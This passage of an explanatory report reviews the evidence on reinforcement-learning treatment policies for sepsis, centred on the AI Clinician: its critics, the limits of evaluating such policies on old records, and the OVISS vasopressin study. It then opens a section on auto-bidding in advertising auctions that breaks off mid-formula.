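Dosing errors are harder to detect in sepsis than in diabetes, where a wrong insulin dose shows up in the next few glucose readings. Some sepsis patients die despite good treatment and others survive bad treatment, so a wrong dose may never be detected.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About 250,000 people a year had it in the UK before the COVID-19 pandemic, and 48,000 of them died, according to Imperial College London. Blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors monitor the *mean arterial pressure*, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and have traditionally tried to keep it above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

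Clinicians can raise a sepsis patient's blood pressure by refilling the vessels with intravenous fluid or tightening them with vasopressors. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, they usually start with at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person, and then give vasopressors if the pressure is still too low. Patients who reach that second step are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital.

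Too much or too little of either intravenous fluids or vasopressors can harm a patient with sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) drew up four clear examples of this with the help of expert clinicians.

| Treatment | Patient | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Pressure below 55 mmHg | Organ failure and death |
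| Highest dose of vasopressor | Pressure above 95 mmHg | Organ failure, bleeding, stroke |
| No fluid | Very low pressure and probably too little blood in circulation | Low pressure continues untreated |
| More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | Normal pressure, with over 10 litres of excess fluid already in the body | Further fluid build-up, organ failure |

Between these extremes, doctors disagree. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) guidelines contain 129 statements, but according to a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, trials have not settled whether early fluid should be given generously or sparingly. When Sivaraman and colleagues gave doctors difficult cases without AI advice, the doctors between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 on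 offer.

Such disagreement leaves room for improvement, but it also makes a bad update hard to notice. If a new policy raised the death rate by one percentage point among the UK's 250,000 sepsis patients, 2,500 more people would die each year. A hospital treating 200 sepsis patients a year would see two extra deaths and could easily attribute them to chance.

### Building the policy

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* describes a system that learned entirely from old records. Its developers, most of them at Imperial College London, used two American databases. The first, MIMIC-III, holds 61,532 intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The developers used the 17,083 admissions with sepsis that met their criteria, learning policies from 80% of them and using the other 20% to choose among the policies.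 For the final test they used eRI, a database of more than 3.3 million patients run by the medical equipment company Philips. After they excluded intensive care units with patchy records, they had 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals.

The data for each patient covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps, so a patient could have up to 18 decisions. Each step had 48 variables, including age, heart rate, laboratory results and the treatment already given. If a variable such as heart rate had several readings within a step, the step used their average.

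No two patients have identical values for all 48 variables, so the developers sorted the steps into 750 groups with a method called *k-means clustering*. The method places 750 centre points among the data and assigns each step to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. These groups became the states. The software based its advice only on which group a patient was in, so it gave the same advice for everyone in that group.

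Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five levels of fluid, from none to more than 530 millilitres in four hours, with one of five levels of vasopressor, from none to more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The reward came only at the end and was plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not.

The developers estimated the effect of each dose by counting which states patients moved to after receiving it. Suppose doctors gave a certain dose 40 times in one state, and 30 of those patients moved to a state worth 60 points and 10 to a state worth 20. The average is 50. Rewards count 1% less for each step of delay, so the dose is worth 49.5. If another dose took half the patients to a state worth 80 and half to one worth 30, it would be worth about 54.5, and the software would rank it higher.

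The value of each state depends on the doses that follow, so the software had to work out both together. It used *policy iteration*, which starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then switches each state to the dose that now looks best, recalculates, and stops when no dose changes. As a precaution, the developers ignored any move between states that they had seen fewer than five times, which kept the software to doses that doctors had used reasonably often.

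A different random sample of patients gives different groups and a different policy, so the developers repeated the whole process 500 times. They scored each policy on the patients not used to train it, using *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing the best of 500 policies tends to favor one that scored well by luck, so the separate test on eRI mattered.

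### What the system advised, and how it scored

The developers estimated a median value on eRI of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. On a scale where death is minus 100 and survival is plus 100, and ignoring the small discount for delay, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Such a large improvement would be surprising. The same developers wrote that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed, and that a fall of even a few percent would save tens of thousands of lives a year. The estimate also depends on how well the weighting method handles long treatment histories, which is a weakness of the method.

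The system advised less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's policy.

The developers' other main finding was that mortality was lowest when actual doses matched the advice, and rose as doses went further above or below it. This does not show that the advice saves lives, because the same pattern can appear when the advice has no effect.

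Suppose that 5% of 200 mildly ill patients and 40% of 200 severely ill patients die, whatever the dose. Because mild cases are routine and severe ones are confusing, doctors and the software agree on the dose for 160 of the mild cases but only 40 of the severe ones.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the advice | 160 mild, 40 severe | 8 + 16 = 24 | 12% |
| Dose differed | 40 mild, 160 severe | 2 + 64 = 66 | 33% |

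Patients whose doses matched the advice die far less often, although no dose made any difference to anyone.

The AI Clinician's own figures suggest that nearly all its agreement with doctors on vasopressors came from times when both chose to give none. Actual doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the system recommended none 70% of the time, so the two must have agreed on giving none at least 53% of the time. Patients who don't need vasopressors are also less likely to die.

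Publicity for the system left out these difficulties. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. That figure is an estimate, because the records show outcomes only for the doses doctors gave.

### The critics and the reply

Three months after the AI Clinician's publication, Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined what such a system would recommend for an individual patient in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They did not yet have the original code, so they built their own version from the published description. They trained it on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. In their published example, the software recommended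 no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period.

Within weeks, the developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, trained on a small and unusual group of patients, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests the doctors had a reason that the data did not record. This is a fair defence of the AI Clinician, since Jeter and colleagues never examined the original system's advice. But the reply gave overall statistics and no patient histories, so it did not show that the original system would have done better.

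The developers had also scored a policy of never giving either drug, and it outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that the scoring was faulty. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the method can score a no-drug policy only on the patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that this bias had not helped the AI Clinician, because a system that benefited from it would mostly recommend giving no drugs, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

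That argument doesn't work. The software learned its doses by policy iteration, and the developers applied the scoring method afterwards. A policy that recommends plenty of vasopressor can still score too high if the patients who count most towards its score needed little treatment. The reply explains the strange result for the no-drug policy, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's own score is accurate.

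The critics were right that the time steps were too long, and the developers largely agreed. Vasopressors act almost at once. If a patient's pressure is 50 for one hour and a vasopressor then raises it to 75 for three, the average over the four-hour step is about 69. The record then shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor and recovered, and the software may learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues called four hours "quite coarse" and said later versions might use shorter steps.

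Jeter and colleagues considered it plainly harmful to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited a randomised trial in which early vasopressor treatment brought shock under control more often, and argued that current practice may rely too much on fluid. This is a reason to test the model's advice, but it does not show that the advice is right. Earlier use of vasopressin, one of these drugs, does not reduce mortality in septic shock, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026). Komorowski and colleagues accepted that their first model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions".

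The AI Clinician's developers had a better answer to the complaint that its reward ignored short-term goals such as blood pressure. Treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes led to more deaths in trials, and patients care about survival. Rewarding survival alone is defensible, but it means the software must learn from deaths weeks later that untreated low blood pressure is dangerous.

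The critics also wanted evidence that the 750 states and the transitions between them described real patients. In response, the developers used their model to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average length of the histories was also nearly the same. This close match is to be expected, because the model was built by counting what happened under doctors' doses. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen under other doses, which the system is meant to recommend.

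The reply also contains a figure that supports the critics. To show that the AI Clinician avoids unusual advice, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less, so those recommendations have the least evidence behind them.

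They also acknowledged that the finding on matched doses relied on averaging each patient's dose differences, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. When they added up the differences without letting any cancel out, they got what they called "a different picture".

Jeter and colleagues had warned that the system could cause great harm if hospitals used it on patients. The developers themselves wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device, and that they had presented it only as a demonstration of the method.

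### Counting dangerous advice

Festor, Jia and colleagues used the four dangerous treatments they had described to check the AI Clinician's advice directly. Their team included safety engineers from the University of York and several of the system's original developers. They searched 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III for moments when a patient fitted one of the four descriptions, then compared what the doctors had done with what the system would have advised.

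The AI Clinician chose the dangerous treatment less often than doctors in three of the four situations. For patients with very low blood pressure and too little blood in circulation, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, compared with the 200-point difference between survival and death. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error.

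| Who chose the treatment | Dangerous decisions | Share of data points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Retraining improved the system only slightly. It still made 88% as many of the decisions that Festor and colleagues call "‘obviously’ dangerous" as the doctors did. One likely reason is that a penalty discourages a bad choice without ruling it out, and a single state can include patients with quite different blood pressures. Software could instead check each patient's readings and block any dose that fits one of the four descriptions. Later learning methods set an explicit limit on such harms.

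Doctors' behaviour is also a doubtful benchmark here. When blood pressure was below 55, they gave no vasopressor and almost no fluid 54% of the time. Intensive care doctors are unlikely to make such an obvious mistake more than half the time. The untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so doctors may have judged that they could tolerate low pressure. Others may have been dying patients whom the researchers had failed to exclude. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high pressure, which would explain part of the apparent overdosing. The records don't contain the doctors' reasons, so a lower count of apparent mistakes doesn't prove that the software's decisions were better.

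The researchers also did not examine whether patients who received the dangerous treatments did worse. They estimated the value of the policies again and got 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. The retrained policy could be expected to score somewhat lower because its score includes the new penalties. The 99.5 is harder to believe, since it would mean that almost every patient with sepsis survived.

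Even so, this was an advance on the 2018 evaluation, because a doctor can look at the four situations and judge whether the system's advice is acceptable, without trusting a single score for the whole policy. Festor and colleagues also mention further dangers that could be added to the list, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs.

### What doctors made of the advice

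A small pilot suggests that specialists could find the original recommendations odd. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed three senior intensive care doctors the records of ten patients and asked what dose they would give and how sure they were. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose fell outside the range that any of the three would accept 23% of the time, compared with 3% for the dose the patient actually received. For fluids, the figures were 10% for the AI Clinician and 13% for the recorded treatment. Three doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, and an unusual dose may be a good one, but the result fits the earlier worry about vasopressors.

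Doctors may nevertheless follow such advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases and showed them the AI Clinician's suggestion for some of them. When doctors saw a suggestion, their prescriptions differed by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid an hour, or more than two litres a day, from those of doctors who saw none for the same patient. Listing the measurements behind the suggestion made no substantial difference.

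On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16 on average, and trainees at 2.55. Yet doctors with a low opinion of AI stayed about as close to its suggestions as those with a high opinion, so a hospital can't count on sceptical staff to offset a bad update. The experiment measured only how much prescriptions changed, so it can't show whether the advice improved them.

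In the mock-ward study by Festor and colleagues, doctors caught most of the unsafe doses. The study tested the doctors rather than the AI Clinician, because the researchers invented all the recommendations, safe and unsafe. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a subtler error would probably be harder to catch. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing a recommendation. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe dose changed their minds when a researcher playing a nurse argued for it.

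Sivaraman and colleagues tested another sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, and its estimated value was higher than the doctors' overall. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, for whom doctors would most want help, its estimated value was no higher than the doctors' and, if anything, lower. In their experiment with difficult cases, doctors working without advice chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. Those given a single recommendation did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

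### Towards the bedside

When the AI Clinician appeared, its developers expected to test it soon. Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that supported the work, announced that the next step was to try the system in UK hospitals.

The first hospital study, called XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the software would read the electronic records of patients in two National Health Service trusts and make recommendations in "shadow mode", hidden from the doctors on duty. Researchers could then compare its advice with the treatment given, at no risk to patients. Shadow mode can also test whether the software copes with live data and with British patients more than a decade after the Boston records end, which old records can't.

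The study was small, with an estimated 15 participants, according to *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*. Its status is unclear. Imperial College London's entry for the follow-up study describes XP1 as finished work in which off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* still lists it as enrolling. No results seem to have been published.

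The follow-up, XP2, would put the system on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. According to MedPath, experienced doctors would say whether the suggested dose seems right, too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. They would also say whether the suggestion will change their own prescription, so XP2 could be the first study in which the AI Clinician affects a patient's treatment.

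XP2 is still listed as not yet enrolling, so as far as the published record shows, the AI Clinician has never directed a patient's care. Eight years after it was announced, the evidence that it would help patients still comes from old records.

XP2 cannot change that, because it is meant to test whether the system works in a busy unit, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The number of patients that trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If the AI Clinician cut the death rate from 22% to 8%, as its 2018 score implies, about 100 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A more believable fall from 20% to 15% would require about 900 in each group. The same chance of detecting a harmful rise from 20% to 21% would require more than 25,000 in each group.

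## How far old records can show that a sepsis policy is safe

The doctors in the AI Clinician's databases followed their own judgement, so the estimate of its benefit depends on patients whose treatment happened to match its advice. These patients are far fewer than the total number in the databases.

### How 3,855 patients become 25

If *w* is the weight that importance sampling gives to each patient's history, the effective sample size is

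(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

where Σ means the sum over all patients. In the earlier example of a clinic with ten patients, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 32.5, which gives the effective sample size of about three.

This number shrinks with each decision because the weights multiply. It shrinks fastest for a fixed policy, which recommends a single dose in each state. Once a doctor gives any other dose, that patient's weight falls to zero and stays there. Suppose doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each four-hour step. After five steps, 33% of patients still count. After 18 steps, the longest history in the AI Clinician's data, 1.8% do. Out of 3,855 patients with histories that long, about 69 would still count.

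*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports even fewer matches in a test group of 3,855 sepsis patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the doses the learned policy recommended at every step. That count is generous because it includes every patient with a weight above zero, while the formula gives a lower number whenever the weights are unequal. Even a policy of always giving the dose that doctors most often chose in each state matched only 167 patients.

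About 21% of the patients in this dataset died. An estimate of that rate from 25 patients has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for all 3,855. Twenty-five patients are therefore too few to reliably tell a policy that halves deaths from one that has no effect on them.

The matching patients also tend to have shorter stays. If doctors agree with a policy 80% of the time, a four-step stay has a 41% chance of matching throughout, while an 18-step stay has a 1.8% chance. Gottesman and colleagues' matching patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. The estimate therefore provides the least evidence about long, difficult stays, which involve the most decisions.

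Other ways of scoring the policy also had problems. Plain importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted versions gave believable values, but these varied too much to rank the policies with confidence. Scoring the policy on a model fitted to the records gave about 70, which would require no deaths and stays less than half their usual length.

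Gottesman and colleagues also tested the kind of graph that the AI Clinician's developers had used to show that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the doses it recommended. They drew it for their own learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three graphs had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most doses are tiny compared with the largest ones, so all three policies usually recommended something close to no dose, and the graphs mainly showed that sicker patients get more drugs.

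A candidate policy that stays close to what doctors do keeps far more of the data. Suppose doctors give a high dose 20% of the time at each step. After 18 steps, a candidate that gives it 30% of the time would have an effective sample size of about 1,300 out of 3,855, while one that gives it 80% of the time would have an effective sample size of about one. In their later guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues concluded that old records are most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. Old records are therefore least useful for verifying the large improvements that make a learned policy attractive.

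### What the doctor saw and the database did not record

More patients would make these estimates less noisy, but would not correct for information missing from the records. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in a database, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are much sicker. A vasopressor would cut everyone's risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% for the sicker half and from 10% to 8% for the others. Doctors give it to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others. Of the 500 treated patients, 168 die (34%), compared with 90 of the 500 untreated patients (18%). Based on the records alone, the drug would appear to nearly double the risk of death.

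Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There were no untreated patients to compare them with, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors rarely tried, might work better.

Doctors may also stop a treatment for reasons unrelated to whether it works. For example, they may withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient and the family have chosen comfort over further treatment. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such cases by looking for patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer on them when the records ended, and died within 24 hours. That rule is only a guess at what the doctors intended. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023),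 which uses the same Boston database, also says that doctors probably relied on information missing from the database.

### Guessing how likely each dose was

Small errors in the estimated probabilities of doctors' choices build up over a long stay. Suppose the true probability is 0.80 at every step, but the model estimates 0.74 for one patient and 0.86 for another. After 18 steps, the first patient's weight is about four times what it should be, and the second's is about a quarter. The first patient therefore counts about fifteen times as much as the second, when they should count equally.

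Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured this effect in a simple navigation task where they knew the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 could change a policy's estimated value by more than 50%.

Raghu and colleagues then compared four ways of estimating doctors' choices in sepsis. A neural network put 21% of the total probability on the wrong doses for the least ill patients and 43% for the most ill. A simpler method, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients, put 13% and 20% on the wrong doses. The comparison may favour the simpler method, because they had no true probabilities for sepsis and used similar patients in a separate group as the standard. But the simpler method also gave smaller errors when they used importance sampling to predict outcomes they already knew.

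Researchers can partly check whether the weights work. Good weights should make patients who received different sequences of doses have similar recorded measurements, as random assignment would. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis problem with up to 18 steps. In patients not used to fit the model, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. When they considered only fluid doses, which left five actions instead of 25, weighting helped for four steps.

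Spear and colleagues showed that two common methods of controlling extreme weights, which appeared to solve the problem, made the weights nearly equal over many steps. This is much the same as not weighting at all. The researchers concluded that existing studies of this kind cannot be considered statistically robust. The check can't distinguish between missing information, a poor model of doctors' choices and noise as the cause, and passing it would not prove that an estimate is right.

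### The same records, very different advice

A learned policy also depends on choices researchers make before training. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a form of Q-learning on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients and changed one choice at a time. The table shows how often each version recommended no vasopressor.

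| Version | No vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 84% |
| Lu and colleagues' standard version | 40% |
| Similar network for summarising the patient's history | 23% |
| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | 29% (doctors: 74%) |
| No information about earlier doses | 0% |
| Standard version with different random starting points | 27% to 48% |

Leaving out earlier doses is clearly a mistake, because it led the software to recommend vasopressors for everyone at every step. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do worse, and doctors are less likely to give them more. Without data on earlier doses, the software may treat the decision to hold back as the cause of the poor outcomes. Lu and colleagues note that all three earlier systems using this kind of Q-learning for sepsis had omitted treatment history. The AI Clinician included it.

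The other choices are harder to settle, because there is no medical reason to prefer one network or random starting point over another. Policies trained from different starting points gave different advice but had similar estimated values, so those values were no help in choosing between them. If a hospital retrained such a system, patients could start getting very different doses while the estimated value hardly changed.

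Methods closer to the AI Clinician's are also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the process from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for a reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Results varied with the scoring method and the problem setup, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones.

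The treatments available to the software also affect its choices. Gottesman and colleagues found that software whose only possible action was to put patients on a breathing tube did so noticeably more often than doctors. The overuse disappeared when the software could also choose fluids and vasopressors. It had identified patients who needed more care, but a breathing tube was the only treatment it could choose.

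### Reading individual patients' histories

A single score can hide advice that a doctor would recognize as wrong. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician using its published code and 20,090 intensive care admissions. They looked for unusually aggressive recommendations and surprisingly good predicted outcomes, simulated what the model predicted would happen, and compared those simulations with the patients' medical notes.

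One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. The usual treatment for patients in her state was 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but the model recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose. Her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, so following the recommendation would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs.

The recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom had received that treatment in the same state and survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If both treatments were equally good, there would still be a 60% chance that all six patients survived. The original developers required at least five cases, so six were enough.

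The model often recommended treatments that doctors had rarely given to similar patients. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 patient states where doctors had least often chosen the recommended treatment. These states accounted for 26% of the training data. In each one, doctors had given the recommended treatment an average of 6.4 times and the usual treatment 154.5 times. They usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the model recommended a vasopressor in 87, often at a high dose.

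Another patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour, which doctors discovered only later. He died, but in all five simulations the model predicted he would survive at least 90 days if given limited fluid and vasopressors. The model had no information about the tumour, and limiting those drugs would not have treated it.

Ji and colleagues also found that the model simulated patients leaving intensive care while still on vasopressors. This happened in 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge. The error arose partly because the developers had cut off long records after a fixed number of steps and treated the cutoff as the end of the stay. As a result, the model predicted that a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment.

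Ji and colleagues showed that the lengths of simulated and real stays were distributed quite differently, with many more very short stays in the simulation. This weakens the developers' defence that the average lengths were nearly the same.

Ji and colleagues chose their two patients because the model's behaviour looked suspicious, so those cases alone don't show how often it fails. Their method can find faults to fix before a trial, but it can't show that a corrected policy would save lives. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes a related automated check that changes a simulated patient's condition in a controlled way and tests whether the advice follows sepsis guidelines.

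### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems by asking a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. The patients in their study, called OVISS, were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, their software decided only whether to add a second one, vasopressin. The researchers trained it on records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on records from 628 other patients at the same hospitals and 10,217 at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US.

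At those outside hospitals, the software would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The software also tended to start it when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the software's rule (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27%).

Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, then calculated that an unrecorded difference would have to be associated with both following the rule and the risk of death, each by a factor of 1.46, to explain the result. By the same standard formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors treated that source, for example by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly matter that much.

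They also tested whether following the rule predicted if deaths fell in odd- or even-numbered time blocks, which it shouldn't. The odds ratio was 1.17, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.44. That interval is consistent with no association, but also with a false association larger than the main result.

The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. In the separate group of 628 California patients, the software's estimated advantage in reward was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

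In The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for clinicians, Hrishee Vaidya questions the reward. The reward gave one point for each hour a patient survived in intensive care and subtracted 20 for death. Counting only these points, a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scored the same as one who died in intensive care after 44. Vaidya notes that the learning method could also select, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation.

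The software might also have used vasopressin heavily partly because it lacked alternatives, as with the breathing tubes. It could not give more fluid or change the norepinephrine dose. Even when both the software and the doctors started vasopressin, they did so in the same hour for only 14% of patients.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before bedside use. About 40% of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If the rule lowered that to about 35%, roughly what the main result implies, a large but feasible trial of about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

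### Checking the evaluation in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can run a new policy and check whether an evaluation method predicted its results correctly. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses this approach to study the common practice of dividing records into equal time steps. Vaidya also wrote the OVISS review.

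They began with the real records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips. When doctors raised the insulin rate in response to high glucose, they typically did so about 14 minutes after the reading. If both events fall in the same four-hour step, a standard way of processing the data pairs the new insulin rate with readings from the step before, so the high reading appears to come after the increase it prompted. Dividing the records into steps reversed the order of more than 70% of the pairs of high readings and rate increases.

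Frost and colleagues then trained three learning methods on data from simulated people with type 1 diabetes. One set of data kept the original, irregular timing of decisions, and the others used steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. With four-hour steps, all three methods produced policies that did worse than the one that had generated the data.

The usual evaluation would not have revealed this. Frost and colleagues used *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a model on the records to predict a policy's return. On the two-hour and four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. On data with the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate, and the two more advanced learning methods beat the existing policy.

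Researchers can correct the fault found in this experiment, but the experiment involved insulin, not sepsis drugs. The time between decisions in the simulator was also random, whereas doctors act faster when a patient is deteriorating. Frost and colleagues did not test methods like the AI Clinician's, which first build a model of how patients change. Their results give reason to distrust four-hour steps in sepsis, but they don't show how large the error is there.

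Agreement between two evaluation methods does not prove that a policy is safe either. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a policy in which a language model proposes doses similar to those doctors give, and a second model chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. On held-out patients from the Boston database, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The estimate came from a method that combines importance sampling with a model's predictions, and fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result. Staying close to doctors' choices makes the estimate more reliable, but both methods use the same records, so missing information could bias both in the same way, and the confidence interval does not account for that bias.

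Few researchers have gone beyond such estimates. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 in which software learned from existing data. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on old records, two used simulators and three ran trials in people.

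## Bidding for advertisements on a fixed budget

Researchers can learn more from old auctions than from old hospital records. If a log includes the highest rival bid for each impression, they can work out whether a different bid would have won and what it would have cost, whereas hospital records don't include the effects of doses that doctors never gave. Bad bids put money at risk rather than lives, but Chandak and colleagues cite both risks as reasons to make updates safe.

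### The auction for each impression

When someone opens a page with space for an advertisement, the seller asks for bids and passes on details such as the site, the time and the visitor's location. Each advertiser's software estimates what showing its advertisement to that visitor is worth, usually from the predicted chance of a click or a purchase, and bids immediately. The highest bidder's advertisement appears. This is called *real-time bidding*, and it began in 2009, according to *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025).

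In a *second-price auction*, the winner pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser with no budget limit should therefore bid exactly what the impression is worth. If it is worth 5 cents, bidding 4 does not lower the price the winner pays, which is the rival's bid, and it loses the impression if the rival bids 4.5. Bidding 6 wins additional impressions only when they cost more than 5 cents.

Most advertisers do have a budget. They often fix one in advance because they find it hard to put a monetary value on a click, as *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out. Many no longer choose their own bids either. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe services in which the advertiser enters a daily budget and a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible, and software sets every bid. The software's task is to

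maximise Σ *xᵢvᵢ* while keeping Σ *xᵢcᵢ* ≤ *B*

where *vᵢ* is the value of impression *i*, *cᵢ* is its price, *B* is the budget, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the advertiser wins the impression and 0 if not.

### Why the best bid is value divided by λ

An advertiser who knew the whole day's prices in advance would buy the impressions with the most value per dollar first and continue down the list until the budget ran out. If λ is the value per dollar at that cutoff, the advertiser should buy an impression with value *v* and price *c* when *v*/*c* is at least λ, or equivalently when *c* is at most *v*/λ. In a second-price auction, a bid of *v*/λ wins when the price is below *v*/λ and loses when it is above, so the software needs to know λ but not the individual prices.

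Zhang, Ren and Wang (2016), in *Optimal Real-Time Bidding Frameworks Discussion*, reach the same rule with calculus. Their method subtracts a charge of λ for each cent spent, so that the software maximises

Σ *xᵢ*(*vᵢ* − λ*cᵢ*) + λ*B*

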